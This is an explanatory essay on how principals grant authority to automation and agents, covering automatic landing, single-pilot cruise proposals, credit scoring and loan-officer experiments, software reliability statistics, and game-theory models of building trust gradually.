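Airlines can gather evidence about the automatic landing system by using it in clear weather, when the pilots can see the runway throughout and take control if the aircraft drifts. This is close to shadow running, except that the system actually lands the aircraft. These flights test the equipment well, because fog has little effect on a radio beam, but they are a weaker test of the crew, who have not yet had to decide what to do when they can see nothing outside.

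### A captain's first hundred hours

The captain's own experience also affects the weather in which they may land. Under US airline rules, a captain with less than 100 hours in command of a particular type must add 100 feet to the published decision height and half a mile to the required visibility. If an approach normally requires 200 feet and half a mile, this captain needs 300 feet and a mile, and may have to divert to another airport when a more experienced colleague could land.

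The rule applies even to a captain with 5,000 hours in command of another type. That captain knows how to judge weather and lead a crew, but the new aircraft may approach faster, respond differently to the controls, have different autopilot modes and put the pilot's eyes at a different height above the runway. These differences matter most when there are only a few seconds to react.

A captain who has already spent at least 100 hours in command of another type can replace up to 50 of the new hours with landings, at one landing per hour. This takes into account that ten hours over the Atlantic may include only one landing.

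This rule is partly based on time served, like the driving licence that lifts its restrictions at 18. A captain can complete 100 hours without landing particularly well. But the restriction applies only to the approaches that leave the least room for error, and the captain can carry a full load of passengers from the first day.

### A request to let one pilot sleep

Aircraft manufacturers have also asked for automation to be given more authority. Large airliners need two pilots, but under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as having both at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the main report, drew on a large survey, interviews with industry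 and two sets of simulator experiments.

Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The new rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, probably too long to treat as a slightly extended nap. Rutten and colleagues found several problems:

- In a simulation study, a pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors cannot do this as reliably. Software that looks for strange control inputs may notice nothing for a long time, because a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls.
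- A sleeping pilot can remain mentally impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. Many participants found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, especially when the person waking up was the captain.
- A lone pilot has nobody to check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot came back.
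- Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout.

Some results were more favourable. Pilots rated their workload while alone as comfortable or lower, though they were bored. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. It also had few participants.

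The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some of the systems meant to help a returning pilot catch up, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. Better equipment might solve some of the problems they found. But the manufacturers were asking for more authority, so it was up to them to supply the evidence.

EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the agency had indicated in January that cockpits would have to change first. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its concerns about workload, fatigue and incapacitation closely match EASA's.

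EASA has left open new ways of operating in the longer term, but for now it wants manufacturers to prove new monitoring and assistance systems on ordinary flights with two pilots. That would provide the missing track record without EASA first granting the authority. If a sensor fails to detect that one pilot has fallen asleep, the other can still wake them, and the airline can record the failure.

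## Lending decisions move from loan officers to scoring models, 1958 to 2025

EASA would not let automation stand in for a resting pilot until manufacturers had proved it on ordinary flights. Banks gave statistical models authority over loans decades earlier, and far less formally. The American firm Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, and British branch managers later found it increasingly hard to overrule a score. Lending also provides some of the best evidence on delegation, because several lenders have randomly assigned who decides on a loan or what information the decision-maker gets.

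### What a credit score computes

A credit score is an estimate, in a single number, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Statisticians take past loans whose outcome the lender knows, measure how strongly each fact on the application form went with repayment, and turn the results into points. In the invented scorecard below, a score of 100 means that ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 20 points doubles those odds:

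score = 100 + 20 × log₂(odds of repayment ÷ 10)

| Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Owns: 40 points | Rents: 20 points |
| Time in current job | Two years or more: 30 points | Less: 10 points |
| Late payments in the past three years | None: 50 points | Any: 10 points |

A tenant with a steady job and no late payments scores 20 + 30 + 50 = 100. The odds of repayment are ten to one, so the risk of default is one in 11, or about 9 per cent. A homeowner with the same other answers scores 120, for odds of 20 to one and a risk just under 5 per cent. If the tenant had paid a bill late, the score would be 60 and the risk about 29 per cent. The lender can add up the points because the model assumes that each answer multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other answers are.

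The bank still needs a cut-off. Suppose it earns £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £1,000 on a default. At a score of 100, where the odds of repayment are ten to one, the profit on ten good loans just covers the loss on one bad one, so the bank should refuse anyone who scores lower. If it charged more interest and earned £200 on each good loan, it would break even at odds of five to one and could lower the cut-off to 80.

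The cut-off is an authority limit measured in risk instead of money, and people at head office set it. With two cut-offs, a bank might approve everyone who scores 120 or more, refuse everyone below 80, and send the applications in between to a loan officer. The officer would then see only doubtful cases, which would make it hard to compare the officer's results with the model's.

### From advice to decision in British banks

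British mail-order companies used credit scoring in the 1970s, and banks adopted it widely in the 1980s. The banks wanted to cut costs, handle more customers and reduce bad debts, many of which they blamed on the loan interview. Retired managers in *The computer says no* recall that banks scored personal loans first and small-business loans later. One manager recalls personal-loan scoring starting at Barclays in about 1982. One large bank was still not scoring business loans in the late 1980s, and Scottish managers still had a good deal of freedom over business lending in the early 1990s.

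It made sense to score personal loans before business loans. A bank makes thousands of similar personal loans, so it soon has enough repayments and defaults to estimate the points in a scoring model. Business loans are fewer and larger, and the businesses differ more from one another.

Scores also began as advice that managers could override, but overriding them became increasingly difficult. The same happened at Bank of Scotland. The Barclays manager got into trouble for refusing personal loans to customers whom the score accepted. He knew their history and thought the debt would be too much for them, but the bank told him that this was not relevant.

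While scores were only advice, the banks could have built a track record for them, much as shadow running does for a machine. The manager and the model each assessed the same customer, so when they disagreed, the bank could later have checked who was right, but only if the manager had made the loan. If he refused someone the score accepted, the bank could not find out whether that customer would have repaid. To test the Barclays manager's judgement, the bank would have had to make some of the loans he advised against and record the results. None of the managers mentions such a test, or a level of accuracy that scoring had to reach before its advice became binding.

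The managers' disagreement over the accuracy of scoring was mainly about business loans. Most saw scoring as necessary for personal loans, but most objected to it for business lending, which one of them called "a much finer art". They thought a formula would miss what an experienced manager learned from dealing with a customer. They also had more to lose from scoring business loans, because their status and promotion depended on business lending. Their memories can't settle whether they were right about its accuracy, but later experiments help.

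### Protection from blame

A former Midland and HSBC manager recalled that scoring "protected" the branch if a loan went into default, because the loan had passed the score at the time. A Bank of Scotland subsidiary that introduced scoring in the 1980s presented this protection to its staff as a major selling point.

The protection covered only managers who followed the score. A manager who overrode it and lost money could defend the decision only with his own judgement. Even managers who were right more often than the model therefore had a reason not to override it. A low override rate is poor evidence that a model is good, since people may just be afraid to disagree with it.

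Scoring also made it less clear whose authority the bank should reduce after a run of bad loans. Before scoring, the bank could cancel the manager's authority to sign for loans. The people who built the model and chose the cut-off are responsible for a scored loan, and the branch may not know who they are.

American mortgage lending divided the responsibility more explicitly. In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced the automated underwriting systems Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter. A lender enters the borrower's income, debts, credit history and details of the property. The system either approves the loan or refers it to a human underwriter, who may still approve it. When the system approves a loan, the lender generally no longer has to guarantee that the borrower was creditworthy, so the company buying the loan, which designed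 the system, bears the risk that it misjudged the borrower. The lender still answers for the accuracy of the information it entered.

### What a distant approver misses

A bank can also take a decision away from the person who met the borrower by sending the file to someone more senior. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) examines what happens to the loan officer's knowledge when a bank does this. The study covers all 424 large corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each firm, a loan officer collected the audited accounts, visited the premises and graded matters such as the quality of management from 1 to 7. The bank's credit manual determined in advance which of five levels in the hierarchy would approve the credit, so the officer could not choose who would judge the file.

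At the two lowest levels, the size of the credit line depended heavily on the officer's grades. From the third level up, it depended much less on the grades and more on the firm's accounts, and the two changes were similar in size. A firm with good accounts and a poor grade for management therefore got a larger credit line if its file went up the hierarchy, and a firm with the opposite profile got a smaller one.

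How much managers relied on a loan officer's grades depended more on their distance from the officer than on their rank. Third-level managers approved credit for 54 firms. In 17 of these cases, the manager worked in the same branch as the loan officer and relied on the grades much more than third-level managers elsewhere did. Grades from officers with at least seven years at the bank also kept more of their influence, perhaps because senior managers had learned how to interpret them.

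Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels, though they warn that Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes defaults there a poor measure of judgement. Loans more clearly suffered at the Indian bank that Skrastins and Vig studied, where they performed worse under an extra layer of management. Differences between the borrowers probably explain much of this contrast. The Argentine firms had audited accounts and an average credit line of $16.6 million, so a distant manager still had plenty of written information to judge them by. The Indian loans went to individuals and averaged about $1,300. Skrastins and Vig still think the Indian bank as a whole probably gained from its reorganisation, because regional offices had more time for other work, but they had no comparison bank to test this against.

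### One officer signs the rating

Until 2002, groups of loan officers at a large state-owned bank in China rated borrowers from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest), and no individual was responsible for the rating. After China joined the World Trade Organization, the bank made individual officers sign the ratings and held them liable for bad loans that resulted from inaccurate ratings. A committee still gave final approval. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from after it.

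The old ratings barely predicted repayment. Of the loans rated 3, 57.7 per cent were repaid in full and on time, compared with 56.1 per cent of loans rated 7, which were supposed to be much safer. Firms that had defaulted in the previous year tended to get slightly better ratings than similar firms that had not. After the reform, 72.8 per cent of loans rated 3 and 95.2 per cent of loans rated 7 were repaid on time.

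Repayment improved at both ratings, which may be largely because of China's economic boom and healthier borrowers. The gap in repayment between the ratings is stronger evidence, as it grew from nothing to more than 22 percentage points. But the bank changed several parts of its lending process at once, and Qian and colleagues had no similar bank without a reform to compare it with. They did find that the reform changed how ratings influenced interest rates more in coastal provinces, where bank officials said staff were better trained and made fewer mistakes applying the new rules.

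Because the ratings had officers' names on them, the bank could also track each officer's record. Among 299 officers, those whose share of fully repaid loans was 20 percentage points higher were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted. Such links between loan outcomes and officers' careers have rarely been measured. Ratings also predicted repayment better when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer, which fits what Liberti and Mian found about distance.

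### Showing a committee the score

British banks used scores to take authority away from branches, but the Colombian bank BancaMia used them to help its branches decide more cases themselves. BancaMia lends to very small businesses, few of which have audited accounts. A loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides. If they can't, they send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager, who earns at least four times as much as a loan officer.

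Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a four-month experiment in eight branches. As a committee began to discuss each application, a research assistant in the room assigned it at random to one of three groups:

- The committee decided without a score, as usual.
- The committee saw the score from the start.
- The committee recorded a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

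Without scores, committees failed to decide 11 per cent of applications. Scores reduced that by 4.6 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Referrals to regional managers fell by nearly half, and requests for more information by about a quarter. When committees had to record a provisional decision before seeing the score, three-quarters of the improvement came at that stage, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards.

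So the committees made more decisions mainly because they expected a score. The model used only what was already in the application file, including the loan officer's impression of how well organised the business was. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores gave members more incentive to use what they already knew. They can't identify the exact reason, but they suggest that members may have worried less about their reputations when a score could help justify a decision that later went wrong.

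This resembles the protection that the British manager described, but the results were better. Committees spent more time on difficult applications, and the pilot branches had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than comparable branches. The committees still had to make the decisions, and their members' bonuses still depended on how the loans performed. A British manager who was not allowed to override a score had much less reason to think about the customer.

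### Adding human discretion to a model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what people add to a model's recommendations. They worked with a company that advises suppliers on trade credit, which lets customers pay for goods later. The company's neural network predicted which customers would pay late and recommended a credit line for each customer. The study covered 428 suppliers with almost 500,000 customers in total. The researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommendations, and asked them to use their "expertise and private information".

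Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' payment behaviour and later credit scores improved relative to the other group. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial accounts nor a social media presence. For public companies and for private firms on social media, discretion made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues think the model had already captured much of what people could learn about those firms.

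Suppliers with the slider did worse on credit risk where they faced strong competition for a customer. They also gained more future orders, so some may have accepted the risk deliberately. The model predicted only late payment, but the suppliers also wanted sales. An override that looks like an error when judged only on late payment may therefore be a reasonable choice for the lender.

The experiment was short, and one of the researchers, Costello, sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Both groups of suppliers had the model's recommendations, so the experiment did not compare people to a machine.

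### Human and machine underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) makes that comparison at one of the ten largest American car lenders, which randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an automated system. The 2020 version of the study, which covered 140,000 applications, reports that loans from the automated system earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults. If 100 of every 1,000 human-approved loans had defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 machine-approved loans would have.

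Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds where underwriters had more to gain from skewing a decision. This suggests that they did worse partly because they put their own interests ahead of the lender's, and not only because they were less skilled.

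Other research is more favorable to loan officers. The World Economic Forum (2014) published an economist's argument that they were valuable despite their biases, even alongside a model with more than 700 data points on each borrower. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers make decisions with advice from an AI model. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information (knowledge that is hard to verify or put into numbers) and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

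According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research, officers alone made this company's decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then gave the decision back to officers, with the AI as adviser. British banks had moved in the opposite direction, first using scoring models for advice and later letting them decide.

How a lender asks its staff to use the advice also matters. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Barclays had encouraged its manager to accept the advice without questioning it.

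### Which loans need a person

The results of the two American experiments are consistent with each other. People can improve a model's recommendation in some cases and still do worse than a model when they decide everything themselves. The people in the two experiments also had different information. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years, while an underwriter at a large car lender usually works from a file and never meets the buyer. If the file holds everything the underwriter knows, a model can use the same facts more consistently, without a bonus or friendship distorting the result.

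Records from ordinary lending can mislead because they depend partly on which cases reach a person. Suppose a model approves 900 easy applications, of which 2 per cent default, and refers 100 difficult ones to an underwriter. If the model had decided those as well, 12 per cent of the loans it approved would have defaulted. Of the loans the underwriter approves, 9 per cent default. She has done better than the model would have, but her default rate is still more than four times its rate on the easy cases. Surgeons who take the sickest patients have the same problem. Jansen and colleagues avoided it through random assignment.

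Their results also cast doubt on the usual practice of using a model for simple loans and sending complex ones to staff, because people did worst on the complex loans. Complexity alone is therefore a poor reason to refer a loan to a person. A better reason is that the person has relevant information the model lacks, as the suppliers apparently did about obscure firms, and has no incentive to misuse the extra discretion. As models draw on more sources of data, fewer loans will meet that test.

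Automation may work less well in unusual economic conditions. The finance researcher Sarah Khoei points out that lenders still differ widely in how far they automate, despite the evidence that automation is profitable. One possible reason is that a model learns from past loans, and the patterns it has learned can stop holding after a shock such as the Covid-19 pandemic. A loan officer might notice that a restaurant with an excellent repayment record has just had to close. But a lender that has stopped training people to judge loans may have nobody ready to take over when the model fails.

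## Theory since 1985 of what a good record proves

The Chinese bank that made loan officers sign their ratings was more likely to promote those whose borrowers had repaid. A principal who promotes people this way has to decide how long a clean record must be to justify a higher limit. That length can be calculated fairly exactly if the only doubt is about competence, but even a very long record can prove almost nothing if the agent may be disloyal. Economists have worked out when that happens.

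### The rule of three

Suppose an officer has made n loans without a default, and let p be the true chance that one of this officer's loans defaults. If the loans are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. An officer with a high p may simply have been lucky, so statisticians look for the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

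Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

For 300 loans without a default, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The officer's true default rate may be far lower. But an officer who loses one loan in 100 on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 loans without a default, and one who loses one in 200 would have about a 22 per cent chance. A single default among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

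A bank can tolerate a default rate of 1 per cent if it charges enough interest. But if a failure would be a disaster that must not happen more than once in a million decisions, the principal needs three million decisions in a row without one to be confident of that from the record alone. At 300 decisions a year, that would take 10,000 years.

The rule depends on three assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If all 300 borrowers grow coffee in the same valley, one bad harvest could ruin them together, and the record is closer to one trial than to 300.
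- Conditions stay the same. Small loans made during a boom say little about large loans in a recession.
- The agent stays the same. A loan officer may grow careless or fall into debt, and a software developer may release an update.

The outcomes also have to be known, and a loan made last month has had little time to default. Choosing whom to promote after seeing the results can mislead a bank too. If 100 officers each have a true default rate of 1 per cent, about five of them will reach 300 loans without a default by luck, so a bank that promotes those five for their records has not picked better lenders than the rest.

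### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers took over the controls of aircraft. Regulators wanted a critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

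t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand, and a 95 per cent chance of only about 53 more. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure if they tested a single copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

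Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward has limited value, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults therefore take longer to find, and fixing them does less good. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run without failure.

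Engineers could instead build several versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli show how misleading the assumption of independence can be. Suppose the versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who took that as proof of independence would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it was. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would have, because different programmers make mistakes in the same difficult places.

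Faster testing works in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that gets one input a month, and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, could meet the standard after 16 days. This doesn't work for a flight computer, which gets ten or more inputs a second. It is more practical for a lending model, since a bank can run thousands of old applications through it in an afternoon. But the tester must also know the right answer to each test, and nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid their loans.

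That leaves evidence from outside the test, such as the developer's earlier work. Littlewood and Strigini found that this adds less than one might expect. If a method of writing software has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that chance is 11/12, so the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent, far above one in a billion. They also considered improving a trusted design in small steps, with each version used long enough to build a record. This can work for machines whose parts interact in simple ways. In large software systems, however, fixes eventually become as likely to make things worse as better.

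Their argument has held up well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine learning in safety-relevant systems, still calls it impractical to prove driverless cars safe by mileage alone.

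Littlewood and Strigini more usefully suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so a plant also needed separate protection. Authority limits serve the same purpose in a bank. Head office does not have to prove that a branch manager will never make a terrible loan if it can afford the worst loan the manager is allowed to make.

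### Using a safe year to justify the next one

A principal who cannot prove that a system is safe for a billion hours may still be able to show that it is probably safe for the next thousand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this more modest claim to manage the introduction of driverless cars. The operator starts small, so that the risk stays acceptable, and uses accident-free operation to justify expanding. Companies were already doing this informally. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues tie each stage to a minimum probability of operating without failure over a limited future period, which they call the confidence horizon.

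A simplified example shows why this is possible. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous fault. They don't know how often a faulty system would fail, so they assume the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. Before the system has run, the risk of failure could be as high as 10 per cent, because a faulty system might fail at once.

Suppose the system then runs for 1,000 hours without an accident. A fault that would cause an accident every few hours is now very unlikely, and one that would cause an accident every million hours is unlikely to do so in the next thousand. The worst case is a fault between these, which would cause an accident about every 1,400 hours. In that case, the chance of an accident in the next 1,000 hours is 2.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion. For the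 next 100 hours, the worst case is only about 0.4 per cent. A short extension therefore needs much less evidence than a long one, and the operator can use the results of each extension to justify the next.

Most of the improvement comes from the 90 per cent, which the engineers had to establish before the system ran. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise find that knowledge from before road testing could help substantially if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety. If the engineers are merely optimistic, the calculation produces a precise but worthless number. Other road users also bear the risk of the early stages, when the evidence is thinnest, without having been asked.

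The forecast also applies only to the same system in similar conditions. A thousand hours in dry weather do not justify driving in snow. Changes to the software are harder to handle, because developers make them all the time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries evidence over from before a change. Their method assumes that the change was an improvement, which has to be justified separately.

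### An agent who chooses when to fail

Unlike an engine, a dishonest agent may behave well until a failure would do serious harm. The calculations above would then no longer apply, because they assume that the failure rate is a fixed property of the agent.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. The other person may be a friend, who always gives accurate information, or an enemy, who gains when the first person decides badly. An enemy who lies at the start loses all influence, so the enemy may do better by being accurate for a while to build a reputation, then lying when a decision is important enough to be worth losing it.

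How much a principal learns from good behaviour depends on how a disloyal agent would have behaved in the same position. Suppose the principal is 90 per cent sure that an agent is loyal, and that a loyal agent always acts honestly. If a disloyal agent acts honestly with probability q each time, then after n honest acts Bayes' rule gives

probability of loyalty = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × qⁿ)

Consider an agent that has a 0.9 probability of being loyal, where a disloyal agent would act honestly each time with probability q. If q is one half, a disloyal agent would act honestly five times in a row with probability 1/32, so five honest acts raise the probability of loyalty to 0.9/0.903, or about 0.997. If a disloyal agent always behaves well at this stage, q is 1 and the probability of loyalty stays at 0.9.

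| How often a disloyal agent would act honestly | After 5 honest acts | After 20 honest acts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.997 | above 0.999 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.938 | 0.987 |
| Always | 0.900 | 0.900 |

In the last row, the principal would learn no more from a thousand honest acts than from one. A cashier who returns a banknote gives almost no evidence of honesty if the manager is watching, but gives some if nobody seems to be looking, because a thief might well have kept it then. The principal therefore learns most from occasions when cheating would have been tempting and seemed safe.

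Canara Bank's lending limits show how authority that rises with each post can give a dishonest officer a reason to wait. Suppose the officer can steal only once, up to the limit of the post, and has an 80 per cent chance of reaching each higher post by behaving well. At a limit of 25 lakh, waiting for 50 is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40 lakh, so the officer does better to wait. The same holds at 50, 75 and 300 lakh. The officer steals only as an assistant general manager, with a limit of 500 lakh and no higher personal limit to wait for. Real banks have other defences, and few officers could steal an entire loan. Even so, under limits like these, an honest officer and a patient thief would both build a long, spotless record.

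The principal benefits from the useful work the thief does while building a reputation, and Sobel points out that this can justify long relationships without a binding contract. But it is dangerous to treat that reputation as proof of what the agent will do once the agent has nothing more to gain from it.

### When starting small exposes the disloyal

In the example, the thief waited because each limit was much higher than the last. If every promotion raised the limit by only 10 per cent, waiting at 25 lakh would be worth 0.8 × 27.5, or 22 lakh. The thief would do better to steal at once, and the bank would find out at a cost of 25 lakh instead of 500 lakh. Raising stakes slowly can separate loyal agents from disloyal ones, but only if each increase is too small to make up for the disloyal agent's impatience or fear of losing the chance to steal.

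Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who don't know each other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. He found an equilibrium, where neither partner can gain by changing strategy alone, in which they start small. Low early stakes limit the damage from a betrayal, so two trustworthy partners can learn about each other before they have much to lose.

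The schedule also has to be believable. Suppose a bank plans a five-year probation, and after two years the new officer looks excellent. Both sides would now like to skip the rest. But if officers expect the bank to do this, a dishonest one can behave well for two years to end probation early. Watson therefore looked for an arrangement that the partners would not want to renegotiate later, and starting small was the only outcome that passed a strong version of this test. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), describes another equilibrium, not the one this test selects, in which trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly.

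These results also hold only if the other partner discovers a betrayal soon enough to react. A bad loan may take two years to default. If the bank has raised the officer's limit twice by then, the small early stakes have protected it less than one would expect from the schedule.

### Trust games with students

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested gradual trust with 684 students in 48 sessions at the universities of Vienna and Konstanz. One player, the sender, chose no, low, medium or high trust. The receiver then either returned the trust, which benefited both, or kept the gains. In the basic game, a sender who chose no trust got 24 points. A sender who chose high trust got 56 if the receiver returned it and nothing otherwise, while the receiver got 42 for returning it and 80 for keeping the gains. After every round, each pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing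 again, so games lasted four rounds on average. In a second version, the sender could choose only high trust or none.

One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always returned trust, and the students knew this. Under the payoffs, a selfish human receiver had a reason to return low trust for a while, but never medium or high trust.

A sender should risk high trust at the outset if it earns more on average than refusing. Refusing for four rounds earns an average of 4 × 24, or 96 points. Trusting a trustworthy receiver earns 4 × 56, or 224. Trusting an untrustworthy one earns nothing in the first round and, once the sender stops trusting, 72 over an average of three more rounds. If m is the share of trustworthy receivers, trusting earns more when 224m + 72(1 − m) exceeds 96, which happens when m is above about 16 per cent. The computer supplied trustworthy receivers 12.5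 per cent of the time, so only a few students had to be honest for trusting to earn more.

Kartal and colleagues ran four pairs of games and measured how much of the possible joint gain the players achieved. On their scale, 0 is what players get with no trust, and 1 is what they get if they trust fully and return that trust every time.

| Game | Gradual trust possible | All or nothing | Clear difference? |
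|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.33 | 0.46 | Yes, gradual worse |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.27 | 0.31 | No |
| Trust earns the sender less | 0.38 | 0.38 | No |
| Trust earns less, and three of eight receivers are computers that always default | 0.13 | 0.01 | Yes, gradual better |

Gradual trust helped in the game where betrayal was common and the returns to trust were low, because many senders in that game refused to trust at all unless they could do so in small steps. In the basic game, enough receivers were honest that senders could reasonably trust them from the start, so the cautious early rounds gave up gains. A bank that makes every recruit spend ten years on tiny loans may be giving up gains in the same way.

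Much of the students' behaviour was close to the theory. Between 53 and 69 per cent of senders began with low trust, depending on the game. In the basic gradual game, 59 per cent of human receivers returned low trust in the first round, but only 29 per cent returned medium trust and 24 per cent high trust. Many receivers said afterwards that they had imitated the honest computer in the hope of being trusted with more, which is how Sobel's patient enemy behaves. The students earned an average of about 33 euros.

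The theory was also wrong to imply that no selfish receiver would return high trust, since some students did, apparently out of decency or because they misjudged their own interest. The theory also implied that senders could never lose from having the option to test people, since they could ignore it, but senders did clearly better with the option only in the game with three dishonest computers. Receivers tended to be more trustworthy when senders had to choose between full trust and none. Kartal and colleagues suggest that testing may signal distrust and discourage people who would otherwise have been honest, or that it may teach selfish people to think more strategically. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, being on probation may itself affect how a person behaves.

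### Raising the stakes for a group

Small steps can also help people who have no reason to betray one another but are afraid that someone else will fail to do their part. In July 2010, researchers at Renmin University of China in Beijing put 256 students into groups of four. In each round, every member had 20 points and could contribute a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake.

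Some groups played for 14 points from the start. Others played for 2 points in the first six rounds and then jumped to 14. A third set started at 2 points and went up by 2 each round, reaching 14 in round seven. In that round, all four members contributed in 67 per cent of the gradual groups, 33 per cent of the groups that had jumped, and 17 per cent of the groups that had started at 14.

The groups whose stakes jumped had done about as well as the gradual ones while the stakes were low, so their results over six rounds at 2 points were a poor guide to what would happen at 14. Only a few more people held back after the jump, but one was enough to make a group fail, and groups that had failed once seldom recovered. The researchers had also expected groups that started low and then jumped to do better than groups that started high, but the difference was not statistically clear.

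The experiment then mixed the students into new groups at the high stake. Those from the gradual groups were at first more willing to contribute (86 per cent, against 74 per cent of the others), but the difference disappeared after a round in which many found that their new partners did not reciprocate. Their confidence was largely specific to their original partners. Nobody in this game could gain by letting the others down, so the experiment shows how small steps build confidence but is not evidence that they expose dishonest people.

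### Whose decisions are in the record?

A record is also hard to interpret when two people share the decisions. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager with the right to refuse any loan has little real authority if she knows nothing about the borrowers and signs whatever the loan officer gives her.

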